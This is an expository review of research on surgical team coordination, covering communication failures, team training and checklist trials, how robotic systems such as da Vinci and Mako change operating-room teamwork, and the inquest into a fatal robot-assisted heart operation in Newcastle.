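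Zheng and Swanstrom (2007), in *Assessing Team Collaboration*, filmed 18 operations for acid reflux and counted anticipatory movements, which one surgeon made to help the other without being told or asked, such as retracting tissue, moving the camera, sucking away blood or cutting a suture. Surgeons who had done this operation together for more than ten weeks averaged 24.4 such movements, compared with 17.9 for pairs with less than five weeks together. The operations took about the same time, 102 and 105 minutes respectively.

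Even so, the surgeons in both groups did most tasks after a spoken instruction or request. *Instructions in the operating room* (Mondada, 2014) analyses how a chief surgeon directs an assistant's hands during an operation and how the assistant responds, and shows how closely such talk fits the work. Skilled assistance therefore includes following a short command quickly as well as acting without one.

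*A laboratory study on anticipatory movement in laparoscopic surgery* (Zheng, Swanström and MacKenzie, 2007) compared pairs with individuals on a much simpler task than an operation. Participants grasped a thread with one keyhole instrument and cut it with another. Eight people worked alone with both hands, and 16 worked in pairs, using one hand each. The pairs finished faster, and they started moving the scissors before the thread was firmly held 96% of the time, compared with 45% for people working alone.

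The pairs probably did better than people working alone because the partner with the scissors had nothing else to attend to. Zheng and colleagues credit a shared mental model, but a person working alone already knows their own plan, so sharing a plan cannot explain the pairs' advantage. The result is better evidence for having an assistant, human or robotic, than for the value of shared knowledge.

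### Does anticipation save time and effort?

In *Anticipation, teamwork and cognitive load* (2018), Sexton, Johnson and colleagues measured anticipation in 12 consecutive robot-assisted prostate removals at a cancer centre in Buffalo, New York. They used three room cameras, the video from the surgeon's console and up to eight microphones. Two trained medical students timed every request between the console surgeon and the rest of the team. A request counted as anticipated if someone met it before the surgeon asked, or without the surgeon asking. After each operation, team members completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration.

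The average operation had 179 minutes of console time and 111 requests, of which the team anticipated 37. Anticipated requests took 5 seconds on average and the others took 26. Requests took up about a fifth of the operating time.

Sexton and colleagues report that anticipation reduced operating time by 7% (8% in their abstract). Saving 21 seconds on each of 37 requests gives a similar figure, 13 minutes out of 179. The calculation holds only if the anticipated requests would otherwise have taken as long as the rest. They may have been quicker to fill anyway, since a nurse can foresee a routine suture more easily than a tool that is still in the storeroom.

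Operations with a higher share of anticipated requests tended to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.44. Anticipation may speed up surgery, or straightforward operations may be both quicker and easier to predict.

Missed predictions caused much longer delays in the robotic operations than in the operations for acid reflux, where the surgeon waited little more than a second for any tool. The two studies counted different things, since Sexton and colleagues included requests for items that someone had to fetch. Changing a tool on the robot also takes longer, because someone at the table has to remove the old one from the robotic arm before inserting the new one.

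However, the more the team anticipated, the higher the mental load reported by the surgeon (correlation 0.74) and by the team as a whole (0.66). Sexton and colleagues suggest that complicated operations increase the surgeon's load and also lead the team to anticipate more. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that operations with more anticipation were shorter, because complicated operations usually take longer. They also report that the assistant surgeon's load drove the result for the team, so anticipating may itself be hard work. Twelve operations by three lead surgeons are too few to decide between these explanations.

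In the paper, better anticipation correlated with a higher load for the surgeon. A later review, *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery*, reports this finding backwards. On this evidence, anticipation probably saves some time, but nobody has shown that it makes the surgeon's work feel easier.

### When silence is risky

Experienced staff enjoy working without words. In University of Iowa Health Care's *Meeting patients where they are*, a nurse says the best feeling is often when "no one's talking, and you're just handing them what they need". But team members who don't speak cannot tell whether they expect the same thing or only believe they do. This hardly matters for most instrument handovers, because the surgeon notices a wrong tool at once and gives it back. It matters much more when a mistake could go unnoticed or there would be no time to correct it.

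When a step is unusual, team members who rely on the normal sequence may expect the wrong tool. The SPLINTS handbook from the University of Aberdeen recommends naming an instrument aloud while handing it over, to confirm the request or when there is an alternative. Its examples of poor practice include failing to mention that a blade is sharp or a suture is short, and gesturing where words would be clearer.

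Teams with new colleagues also need to talk more. For *Managing complexity in the operating room*, Göras, Nilsson and colleagues (2020) held group interviews with 17 nurses, nurse anaesthetists and surgeons at two Swedish hospitals. One nurse explained that a less integrated team has to say who does what, to avoid "parts of the team taking it for granted that others are doing it". The disagreements over responsibility in the Auckland card-sorting study could lead to this problem.

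In a crisis, several people need different things at once, and the usual order of steps is little help. Members of all three professions in the Swedish interviews described communication as central when a situation became critical or the patient's condition changed. Teams can then switch to closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a spoken request back and reports when it is done.

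Suppose an artery bleeds during a gallbladder removal and the suction bottle is full. The surgeon says, "Maria, change the suction bottle, please." The circulating nurse answers, "Changing the suction bottle," and half a minute later adds, "New bottle on, suction working." Using a name makes one person responsible. Repeating the request lets the surgeon catch a misheard word, and the surgeon learns from the final report when it is safe to rely on suction again. The first assistant and the anaesthetist hear the report too, so the new bottle becomes part of the team's common ground.

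*Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics* noted delays when requests were not directed at a specific person. Spoken replies matter most when the surgeon cannot see the response. An analysis of nurses' replies in White's *Communication in Surgical Practice* found that scrub nurses more often answered a request just by acting, while circulating nurses more often spoke as well. Silent responses caused trouble when the nurse could not carry out the request immediately or was out of the surgeon's sight. For the same reason, speech increases in robot-assisted surgery when the surgeon cannot see the scrub nurse. One study cited in *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* found a 75% increase.

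Counting is the clearest example of why team members need to speak even when nothing is wrong. If both nurses silently assume that the other has seen the last swab, neither will discover the mistake. In NHS Scotland's *Video transcript* of a count, the circulating nurse calls out "sponge holder, two" and the scrub nurse replies "One and two", counting each item separately instead of just agreeing. They count the scalpel handles, scissors and forceps the same way. Nurses at Royal Brompton and Harefield count swabs, syringes and instruments in three rounds, log the results and must resolve any mismatch.

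Teams could not reasonably handle every request like this. An operation with 111 requests would need hundreds of extra remarks, and the SPLINTS handbook lists talking to people who are trying to concentrate as poor practice. Good teams therefore have to notice when they need to speak. In *Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses*, a review of recent research, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that fatigue and interruptions weaken nurses' attention and that rigid hierarchies discourage them from raising concerns. This is a particular problem when a junior nurse suspects that the surgeon is following the wrong plan. The nurse has to say so, because silently handing over a different instrument would just look like a mistake.

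## Does better coordination help patients, and can it be taught?

In the winter of 2003, three trained observers spent 90 hours watching 48 general and vascular operations and noting how surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses exchanged information about them. In *Communication failures in the operating room*, Lingard, Espin and colleagues (2004) classed 129 of the 421 exchanges (31%) as failures.

They sorted the failures into four types. Some exchanges failed in more than one way, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

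| Type of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion: the exchange comes too late or at a bad moment | 46% | The surgeon asks whether the patient has had antibiotics more than an hour into the operation |
| Content: information is missing or wrong | 36% | Asked about an intensive care bed, the surgeon says the patient probably won't need one, but not whether anyone has requested it |
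| Purpose: the exchange settles nothing | 24% | Two nurses wonder whether the basin for a donated liver needs ice; neither knows, and neither asks |
| Audience: a key person is absent | 21% | Nurses and an anaesthetist discuss how to position the patient without a surgeon |

Team members in the Auckland card-sorting study also disagreed about two of the tasks in these examples, positioning the patient and arranging intensive care. A team can therefore miss a gap in its shared mental model until someone has to reposition the patient.

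About 36% of the failures had a visible effect, mostly extra work, tension or delay. Only one contributed to a procedural error. In that case, a junior anaesthetist put in an intravenous line that the surgeon considered wrong for a transplant, and replacing it took more than half an hour.

These figures are a poor measure of harm to patients, because the observers could not see infections or other problems that developed after the operation. Lingard and colleagues were also concerned about failures that had no visible effect. A team that asks about antibiotics too late and sees no harm result has little reason to ask earlier next time.

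*Deconstructing intraoperative communication failures* reports a much higher figure. In video of six complex operations, 81% of communication failures led to unnecessary talk or work. Complex operations may leave less room for error, or researchers may notice more when they can replay a recording.

### Do patients of well-coordinated teams do better?

In *Surgical team behaviors and patient outcomes* (2009), observers scored how often US surgical teams briefed each other and shared information, and researchers checked patients' records for the 30 days after surgery. When teams showed these behaviours less often, the odds of death or a major complication were 4.8 times as high. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 17.9, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

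The researchers adjusted this result only for the patient's general health before anaesthesia, not for how difficult the operation turned out to be. If a tumour is stuck to a major artery, the surgeon may stop talking to concentrate, and the patient is also more likely to have a complication. Silence and complications could then occur together without the silence causing the complications.

Difficult operations can also make good teamwork look harmful. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* summarises a 2011 study by Schraagen and colleagues of 40 heart operations on children by one Dutch team. The average score for teamwork and cooperation was 3.19 in operations without later complications, 3.44 in those with minor ones and 3.28 in those with major ones. Cooperation is unlikely to have harmed the children, and the team probably cooperated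 more when an operation was hard.

Other observational results are also mixed. According to a summary from AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care research, Davenport, Henderson and colleagues (2007) found that complications, but not deaths, were less common where surgical staff reported better communication. *StOP?*, the protocol for a Swiss trial, describes an earlier study by the same group in which wound infections were less common when teams talked more about the task and more common when they talked more about unrelated matters near the end of the operation. The difficulty of the operation does not easily explain the finding about unrelated talk, because teams probably chat more when an operation is going well. Distraction while closing the wound is a plausible cause, but an observational study cannot confirm it.

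### Does it help to have worked together before?

Stelzl and colleagues examined 8,546 operations in 14 hospital departments and found fewer complications when the surgeon and the assistant had worked together more often. In *Comment on “The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant”*, Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) note that complications fell markedly over a pair's first 15 operations together. They praise the study's statistical adjustments but point out that an observational design cannot establish cause. For example, a hospital may assign regular pairs to planned daytime operations, while surgeons and assistants who have rarely worked together handle emergencies at night.

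Studies of other pairs and of whole teams point the same way:

- **Time.** *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* cites a study in which operations were 40 minutes shorter when the surgeon had done at least 40 with the same team members than when they had never worked together.
- **Surgeon and anaesthetist.** *Cultural differences in attitudes towards surgical site infections* cites a study linking greater familiarity between the two to better short-term outcomes after digestive surgery.
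- **Cost.** *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* cites Stecher and Ketcham (2023), who found that shared experience raised productivity and lowered costs without reducing the quality of care.
- **Stable teams.** *Operating room organization and surgical performance*, a systematic review of 76 publications, concludes that stable, dedicated teams have better outcomes.

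Familiarity is hard to separate from ordinary experience. A nurse who has done 40 operations with one surgeon may be quick because of the practice, and might be just as quick with a different surgeon. These studies also don't show that familiar teams do better because they share a mental model. The reason could also be that members trust each other more or are less afraid to ask a question.

Still, the results are consistent enough that some real benefit is likely. If most of the improvement comes within about 15 operations, a software update that changed a robotic assistant's behaviour could force the team to repeat that learning period.

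### How people learn to coordinate

Most of this learning happens at work. Zhang and colleagues report that years of experience and specialised training are associated with greater competence among operating-room nurses. According to Lia and colleagues, nurses who show specialised knowledge get to take part in more challenging operations, where they build relationships with surgeons and get better at predicting what the surgeons will need. Nurses who start out less confident may get fewer chances to learn this way.

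In *Operating room organization and surgical performance*, most studies of trainee surgeons learning during real operations found either that their involvement made no difference or that it was associated with longer or less safe operations.

Simulation lets a team make mistakes without harming a patient. NetworkZ, a national programme in New Zealand, runs its simulations in hospitals' own clinical areas, so that staff practise with familiar colleagues and equipment. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* describes a half-day course of three simulations, drawn from about 30 scenarios, with structured debriefings and presentations on teamwork. The programme began in 2016 and has run about 265 courses for more than 3,350 staff.

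The debriefing can correct a mistaken mental model that the simulation has exposed. In UniServices' *NetworkZ simulation training to improve patient safety*, a course leader recalls a healthcare assistant explaining her preparations to a surgeon, who replied, "I didn't know you did all those things." This fits the Dutch survey, in which surgeons knew least about the assistants' work.

Practising together also seems to help with manual work. Edwards, Soussi and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Team Training in Virtual Reality is Superior to Individual Learning*, randomly assigned 40 people to learn a hip replacement in virtual reality, either in live pairs or alone with computer-generated teammates. After five sessions over six weeks, everyone performed the operation on a realistic model with real equipment, and those who trained in pairs did better than those who trained alone.

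A briefing before surgery gives the team common ground, but it goes out of date if the surgeon finds something unexpected. Swiss researchers therefore developed StOP?, a briefing held during the operation. As *Noise in the operating room coincides with surgical difficulty* explains, the surgeon takes 30 to 90 seconds to cover the status of the operation, the objectives for the next steps and possible problems, then invites questions. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon might say, "The triangle is clear, but I can't tell which tube is the duct. I want an X-ray next. If that doesn't settle it, we may have to open. Any questions?" In the before-and-after study *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, staff felt better informed and readier to speak up when surgeons used such briefings.

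Cross-training goes further by having people learn part of a colleague's job. For example, a trainee surgeon might do some of a scrub nurse's work by laying out the instrument table for a simulated operation. The trainee would learn how much work it takes to have a second suture ready, and which requests need advance warning.

Role play is a more common exercise. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions* describes a 2010 study by Weaver in which three surgical teams took a four-hour course based on role play, and staff at another site were the comparison group. Communication, briefings before surgery, mutual support and monitoring improved, but leadership, debriefing and scores on two attitude surveys did not. The course also taught standard ways of passing on information, so its results don't show what learning another person's role would add.

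### How to rate non-technical skills

Hospitals need to score behaviour to judge whether teaching has worked. The two best-known scales for individuals are NOTSS (Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons) and SPLINTS, which is for scrub nurses. NOTSS covers situation awareness, decision-making, communication and teamwork, and leadership. SPLINTS covers situation awareness, communication and teamwork, and task management. Both divide each category into three elements, which a trained observer rates from 1 (poor) to 4 (good).

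One element of NOTSS is establishing a shared understanding. In this invented example, the surgeon cannot identify the gallbladder's duct:

| Rating | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|
| 4: good | Stops, tells everyone the anatomy is unclear, asks for an X-ray, warns that open surgery may follow and checks that the nurse and anaesthetist are ready |
| 3: acceptable | Tells everyone the anatomy is unclear and asks for an X-ray, but doesn't mention open surgery |
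| 2: marginal | Asks the scrub nurse for dye without explaining why, so the anaesthetist learns of the plan when the X-ray machine arrives |
| 1: poor | Carries on cutting in silence and snaps at the nurse who asks whether to prepare dye |

An observer using SPLINTS would watch the nurse at the same moment. A nurse who noticed the surgeon hesitating and asked about the dye would score well for anticipation, even if the surgeon's response was poor.

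Scoring people individually can miss how well they coordinate, because two people may each communicate clearly and still have different plans. Some researchers therefore count acts of coordination. Those in *High-performing trauma teams*, a study of emergency team leaders, include giving information or help before anyone asks and updating the team on the situation.

Higher teamwork scores also don't necessarily mean better results for patients. In *Operating room organization and surgical performance*, better teamwork, as measured by scales such as NOTSS and SPLINTS, may have shortened operations but did not affect the rate of complications.

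### Does team training make surgery safer?

Briefings can reduce the kinds of communication failures that observers counted in 2003. In *Evaluation of a preoperative checklist and team briefing* (2008), surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists at a Canadian hospital met briefly before each operation to go through a checklist. Observers counted an average of 3.95 communication failures per operation in the 86 operations they watched before the change, and 1.31 in the 86 they watched after it. About a third of the briefings had a practical use, such as revealing a problem or filling a critical gap in someone's knowledge. The study had no comparison group, and the observers would have known whether a team was using briefings, but generous scoring alone is unlikely to explain a two-thirds reduction.

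The best-known evidence on deaths comes from hospitals for US military veterans. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that had not yet received it. The programme drew on crew resource management, an aviation method that teaches crews to share information and challenge each other about risks. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so whole teams could train together. Coaches followed up by telephone for a year, and the hospitals had to introduce checklist-guided briefings and debriefings.

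Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Neily and colleagues also found about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter of training. Staff said the briefings had revealed, for example, that one patient was taking blood thinners and that another needed a heart check before surgery.

The percentages make the evidence for training look stronger than it is. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained ones with 15, and both groups ended with 14. Unusually high death rates often fall without any help, because they are partly due to chance. Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching hospitals with similar starting points, and the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. But the health service had scheduled the training partly by each hospital's readiness, and readier hospitals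 may have been improving anyway.

A randomised trial was less encouraging. In *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training*, Duclos, Peix and colleagues (2016) studied 31 hospitals that already used a surgical checklist and randomly assigned some of them to a similar aviation-based programme. The share of patients who died or had a major complication fell from 8.8% to 5.5% in the trained hospitals, but it also fell from 7.9% to 5.4% in the others, so the improvement can't simply be attributed to the training.

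Something else must have improved care in both groups, or changed how hospitals recorded it. The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit from training, because its confidence interval ran from a one-third reduction in the odds of harm to an increase of about a fifth. But the trial is a strong reason to distrust before-and-after studies of team training.

NetworkZ, a national training programme in New Zealand, reached the country's health boards in four yearly waves, so that researchers could compare boards before and after training while others waited. Nineteen of the 20 boards took part, but only 41% of an estimated 3,800 eligible staff attended. Staff rated communication and shared mental models 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale afterwards, but observers saw no important change in teamwork during the surgical checklist. Patients spent an extra 0.12 days, or about three hours, alive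 and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. The researchers could not separate this gain from other changes over time, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

If the 41% of staff who attended were spread randomly across teams, only about 1% of five-person teams would have consisted entirely of trained staff. The weak result is therefore better evidence about training some of the staff than about training whole teams together.

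Some problems in surgery have causes other than the team's behaviour. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, Morgan, Hadi and colleagues (2015) tested a one-day course followed by six weeks of coaching at a British hospital. Trained teams' average score for non-technical skills rose from 71.6 to 75.4, but glitches, meaning small hitches in the operation, also rose from 7.2 to 10.2 an hour.

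*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a similar British study that combined teamwork training with changes to how work was organised. The glitch rate fell from 10.5 to 4.4 in the intervention group and rose from 9.8 to 13.2 in the comparison group. Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the contrast. But it makes sense that a team could learn to communicate well about a missing instrument and still need someone to fix the way instrument trays are prepared.

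More recent work has not settled the question. Sarwani, Sulaiman and O'Keeffe (2025), in *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training*, consider there to be enough evidence that this training improves attitudes and non-technical skills, and review its effect on patients separately. The Swiss group has designed StOP? II, a randomised trial of structured communication during surgery, which should provide better evidence than the group's earlier before-and-after study.

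### Why did the same checklist seem to save lives in one study and not in another?

The World Health Organization's checklist became popular after Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

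*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the province adopted checklists with about 106,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

One explanation is that hospitals can adopt a checklist without using it properly. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubts such figures. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing and the anaesthetist is on the telephone. Lia and colleagues describe research in which senior staff determined how seriously everyone else took the checklist and whether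 others felt able to raise concerns while going through it. That willingness or reluctance could last for the rest of the operation.

Haynes and colleagues had a local leader and management support at every hospital, and they told each hospital where its care was falling short before it introduced the checklist. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or some kind of education, but the hospitals in Haynes's earlier study had volunteered for a closely supervised project.

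The improvement in those eight hospitals may also have had little to do with coordination. The checklist prompts staff to give antibiotics on time and attach a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Both can protect a patient even if the team barely speaks. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held the briefings and introductions meant to improve communication. The study had no control group, so the hospitals may have been improving for other reasons, as hospitals did in the trial by Duclos and colleagues.

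The death rate before the checklist also mattered. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant, while in the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's rate was already 0.71% before the checklist, so it had less room to improve.

*Impact of safe-anastomosis digital training on 30-day anastomotic leak after right colectomy*, a large study from September 2026, examined online training for surgeons who remove part of the bowel and join the ends, together with a checklist for use during the operation. Among patients of trained surgeons, 2.9% died within 30 days, compared with 5.0% of the others. The cause of this difference is also uncertain. The study was not randomised, and more careful surgeons may have been more likely to complete the training. Trained surgeons may also have made different decisions, such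 as bringing the bowel out through the skin when a join looked risky, without coordinating any better with their teams.

Finally, deaths are so rare that even Ontario's study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Its confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This range rules out the near-halving seen by Haynes and colleagues, but not a 10% reduction, which would save many lives across a country.

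By the standard formula, a study needs about 100,000 operations before a change and another 100,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.7% to 0.6%. A hospital that does 5,000 operations a year would need 40 years. Communication failures are far more common, so 172 operations were enough to show that briefings reduce them. It is much harder to find out whether preventing those failures also prevents deaths.

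## What did surgeon-controlled robots change in teamwork and training?

Surgeons have used the da Vinci robot for more than 20 years. It separates team members who used to coordinate by watching each other. The surgeon works at a console outside the sterile area, several feet from the patient, and sees a magnified, three-dimensional picture in its viewer. The first assistant and scrub nurse stay beside the patient, among the robot's arms. In *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*, Fadden describes an operating room that at first seems to have no surgeon, with trainees gathered around a console in the corner.

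A surgeon looking into the robot's console gets an excellent view of the tissue but loses sight of the room. *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* (Clanahan and Awad, 2023) explains that the surgeon cannot see the robot's arms collide or the patient's vital signs change, and may not notice that a nurse has gone to fetch something.

When the surgeon works at a console, the team can no longer read the surgeon's posture and gaze. The surgeon's hands stay on the controls and the viewer hides their face, so the scrub nurse has no open hand or glance to respond to. *Effects of New Technology on the Operating Room Team* (Cao and Taylor, 2004) analysed the flow of information in gallbladder removal with and without a robot, and found large differences in how much and what kind of information the surgeon needed.

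### What people now have to say aloud

In a gallbladder removal with da Vinci, the separation would affect each role roughly like this:

| Role | What the person can no longer see | What the person has to say or work out |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The bedside, the robot's arms and the monitors | Says which instrument to change and who should do it; asks how the patient is doing |
| First assistant | The surgeon's face and hands | Works out the next move from the instruments on the screen; says if suction isn't working or an arm is in the way |
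| Scrub nurse | The surgeon's open hand and glance | Follows the screen to choose the next instrument; says when it is ready |
| Circulating nurse | Whether the surgeon has noticed them leave | Announces trips out of the room and changes of shift |
| Anaesthetist | Whether the surgeon has noticed a change in the patient | Reports the change; checks that the robot is detached before moving the table |

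The screen makes up for some of the lost cues, and implicit coordination continues where two people can see the same thing. A surgeon can signal to the assistant by moving an instrument or the camera, for example. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2023) reports that non-verbal exchanges made up 66% of interactions between surgeon and assistant, who share the console's view, and 50% between assistant and scrub nurse, who can see each other. The figure was only 25% between surgeon and scrub nurse, because the surgeon can see very little of what the nurse is doing.

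Pelikan (2018), in *What's going on there?*, used 68 hours of recordings to compare how surgeons make requests in open and robotic surgery. In open surgery, a request has two turns, such as the surgeon asking for scissors and the nurse handing them over. In robotic surgery, teams struggled to establish common ground, in ways that reminded Pelikan of remote collaboration. Early developers wanted surgeons to operate from far away, and Pelikan argues that this ambition still shapes robots that surgeons use from the same room as the patient.

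Poor sound makes communication harder in robotic surgery. Elprama, Kilpi and colleagues observed nine robotic and five ordinary keyhole operations at four hospitals in Flanders for *Identifying barriers in telesurgery by studying current team practices in robot-assisted surgery*. Surgeons usually gave orders without saying whom they meant, and staff sometimes had trouble hearing the surgeon's amplified voice. An unaddressed order works well enough when everyone can see where the surgeon is looking, but over a muffled loudspeaker the team has to guess both what was said and who it was meant for. Wong and Crowe list having to repeat information as the most frequent communication problem in robotic surgery.

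Not every study has found that the console harms teamwork. In a doctoral dissertation, *How Does Robotic Surgery Influence Communication, Leadership, and Team Outcomes?*, Rogers (2020) compared robotic and non-robotic teams using video and questionnaires and found very few differences. Members of robotic teams did not rate their communication significantly worse. Assistants led more in robotic operations than in keyhole ones, perhaps because someone at the bedside needed to lead.

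Intuitive, which makes da Vinci, funded this research through an educational grant. The result is still believable, because practised teams may have learned to make up for what they cannot see, partly through the extra talk in robotic surgery. Two small studies cited in *Embedding robotic surgery into routine practice* (Randell, Honey and colleagues, 2016) also found this extra talk.

### What surgeons and nurses report

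*Impact of Robotic Surgery on Decision Making* (Randell, Alvarado and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews about robotic bowel surgery, held in 2014 with 44 people at nine English hospitals. The interviewees included 12 surgeons, five trainee surgeons, six anaesthetists and 20 nurses and operating-room practitioners. The interviewers presented ideas from earlier research and asked whether these matched the interviewees' experience. This can encourage agreement, but the interviewees rejected some of the ideas.

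Most of the surgeons thought the console could reduce their situation awareness, and some spoke of "tunnel vision". One gave the example that a surgeon can ask for suction but cannot tell whether the assistant is having difficulty, or why. The surgeons disagreed about how much this mattered. One would have been very concerned to operate without a second surgeon as a "wing man", while another felt "vastly less aware" of the room but thought it made no difference to the operation.

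Nurses and other team members saw themselves as the surgeon's "eyes and ears". They described telling the surgeon about the robot more often than about the patient's condition, which the researchers had not expected. The robot's arms can block each other, and the surgeon finds out only when an instrument will not move as intended. A nurse once stepped in to stop the arms from hitting a patient's head. Someone else still had to watch the robot even though the surgeon was controlling every movement.

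Surgeons were less worried about losing their sense of touch. Several had snapped a suture or made a similar mistake early on because they could not feel how hard they were pulling. They said they soon learned to judge tension by eye, and several credited their earlier experience with keyhole surgery, where they could already feel less.

The console has advantages too. Most surgeons found it immersive, and some said the room was quieter and had no distractions. They could sit comfortably, take a break without scrubbing again, and pause for five minutes to think about a decision. One called robotic suturing "a joy" and said the same stitches would be a nightmare in ordinary keyhole surgery.

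These benefits depended partly on the team. One surgeon could become immersed only with a trusted assistant, and otherwise kept checking where the assistant was pointing the instrument. An immersed surgeon may also lose track of time and persist too long with a difficult operation. The interviews cannot establish whether any of this changed patients' results. Randell and colleagues planned to follow the interviews with observations of real operations.

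### How often does the work get interrupted?

A flow disruption is an unexpected break in the normal progress of an operation, such as a missing instrument, a repeated request or a colliding robot arm. Observers have counted about nine an hour in robotic operations, and nearly 15 an hour during docking, when the team moves the robot into place and connects its arms to the ports in the patient's body. Communication, coordination and equipment problems were the most common causes. Training operations had about 10.6 disruptions an hour, compared with 8.5 in the others.

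In *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025) cite a serious disruption recorded by Catchpole and colleagues. A curved needle caught on a port and broke off inside the patient because the surgeon could not feel the resistance, and the team had to search for the piece. Catchpole and colleagues recommended checklists and better communication because the robot had reduced direct contact between team members.

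Most disruptions are much smaller, and some are useful, such as when a surgeon stops to explain the anatomy to a trainee or pauses to think. Wong and Crowe report that only 14% of interruptions were potentially avoidable.

Estimates of the time lost to disruptions are hard to reconcile. Wong and Crowe report that disruptions took up 20% of operating time and that each one added 2.4 minutes. At nine disruptions an hour, that would come to about 22 minutes, or more than a third of the time. The figures come from different studies, which probably counted different things. Nyein and colleagues found this problem throughout the research. Of the 54 studies they reviewed, seven dealt mainly with flow disruptions, and these typically used their own categories without defining them clearly.

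It is also unclear whether disruptions harm patients. Koch, Quartucci and colleagues (2023) observed urological operations at one hospital and compared disruptions with patients' results and the staff's workload. According to Nyein and colleagues' summary, frequent problems with equipment and patients increased the workload but were not directly linked to complications. Wong and Crowe suggest that teams may deal with disruptions before they affect the patient. If so, a low complication rate could hide how much work the team is doing to keep a robotic operation safe.

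### What changes when the robot stays at the table?

With Mako, the bone-cutting robot, the surgeon stays at the table, so the scrub nurse can still see the surgeon's hands and face. But an additional person, a Mako Product Specialist, attends every operation to set up the robot, help the surgeon with the planning software, support the scrub nurse and deal with faults.

Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration in Surgery*, interviewed five of these specialists in Australia. The least experienced had supported more than 250 Mako operations and the most experienced more than 6,000. They described the job as partly physical. The robot weighs about 400 kg, has stiff wheels and must stand in exactly the right place for the surgeon. One specialist described running across the room to push the robot in, move the software to the cutting stage and then unlock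 the arm.

Parking the robot badly can delay the operation or annoy the surgeon, and one specialist wished the robot could help find the best position. The specialists also have to make sure the right tools, trays and implants have arrived.

One specialist therefore holds much of what the team needs to know about Mako. This reliance on transactive memory is efficient while the specialist is in the room, but specialists often move between hospitals and have to adjust to many different surgeons and nurses.

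Vermeulen and colleagues conclude that designers should consider everyone who works with the robot, not only the surgeon. Their evidence is preliminary and comes from five people in the same job. It does not include the nurses' view of the specialist, or any comparison with operations without a robot. Still, it suggests that people have to do the coordinating the robot cannot do, and that a study of the surgeon alone would miss this added work.

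### The Newcastle heart operation

In early 2015, Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old music teacher, had robot-assisted surgery at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle to repair his mitral heart valve. Neither the hospital nor the surgeon had done this kind of operation before. Pettitt died of multiple organ failure some days later.

*Making robotic surgery safe*, in Medical Technology, reports that the inquest ended in November 2018 with the coroner, Karen Dilks, concluding that Stephen Pettitt had died from complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". The official record, *Stephen Pettitt* (Dilks, 2019), lists the report that Dilks then sent to the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Coroners can send such reports to help prevent similar deaths.

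According to Medical Technology, the surgeons communicated poorly with each other. The surgeon had arranged for two proctors, outside experts who watch an operation and step in if something goes wrong. They left before the end, and Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot* reports that they did not tell the staff. A team that believes expert help is in the room may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

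Other failures came before the operation. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, a law firm's account, states that the surgeon had practised on the robot without supervision and had watched only four such operations. Eastern Eye reports that he had turned down a chance to train. There was also no plan for changing to a conventional operation, and this lack of preparation affected teamwork because the team had no shared plan to follow.

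Stitches were out of line, the surgeon could not position the ring that supports the valve, and the patient bled heavily. The operation also damaged the wall between the heart's upper chambers. The team eventually completed the operation as open-heart surgery, but the delay had injured the patient further.

Better communication might have led the team to change its plan sooner, but it could not have given the surgeon the missing practice. Pettitt's family, quoted in the Oxford Times article *Family wants lessons to be learned after death*, said an investigation had found "significant deficiencies in training and competence". An expert told the inquest that Pettitt would have had a 99% chance of survival with a conventional operation. This is strong evidence against how the hospital introduced the robot, but much weaker evidence about robotic surgery by a practised team.

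In its *RCS statement on need for national guidelines* (2018), the Royal College of Surgeons agreed with the coroner that introducing new procedures needed much clearer rules. Its guidelines followed in 2019. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, surgeons seeking consent for a new procedure should tell the patient how much experience they have of it.

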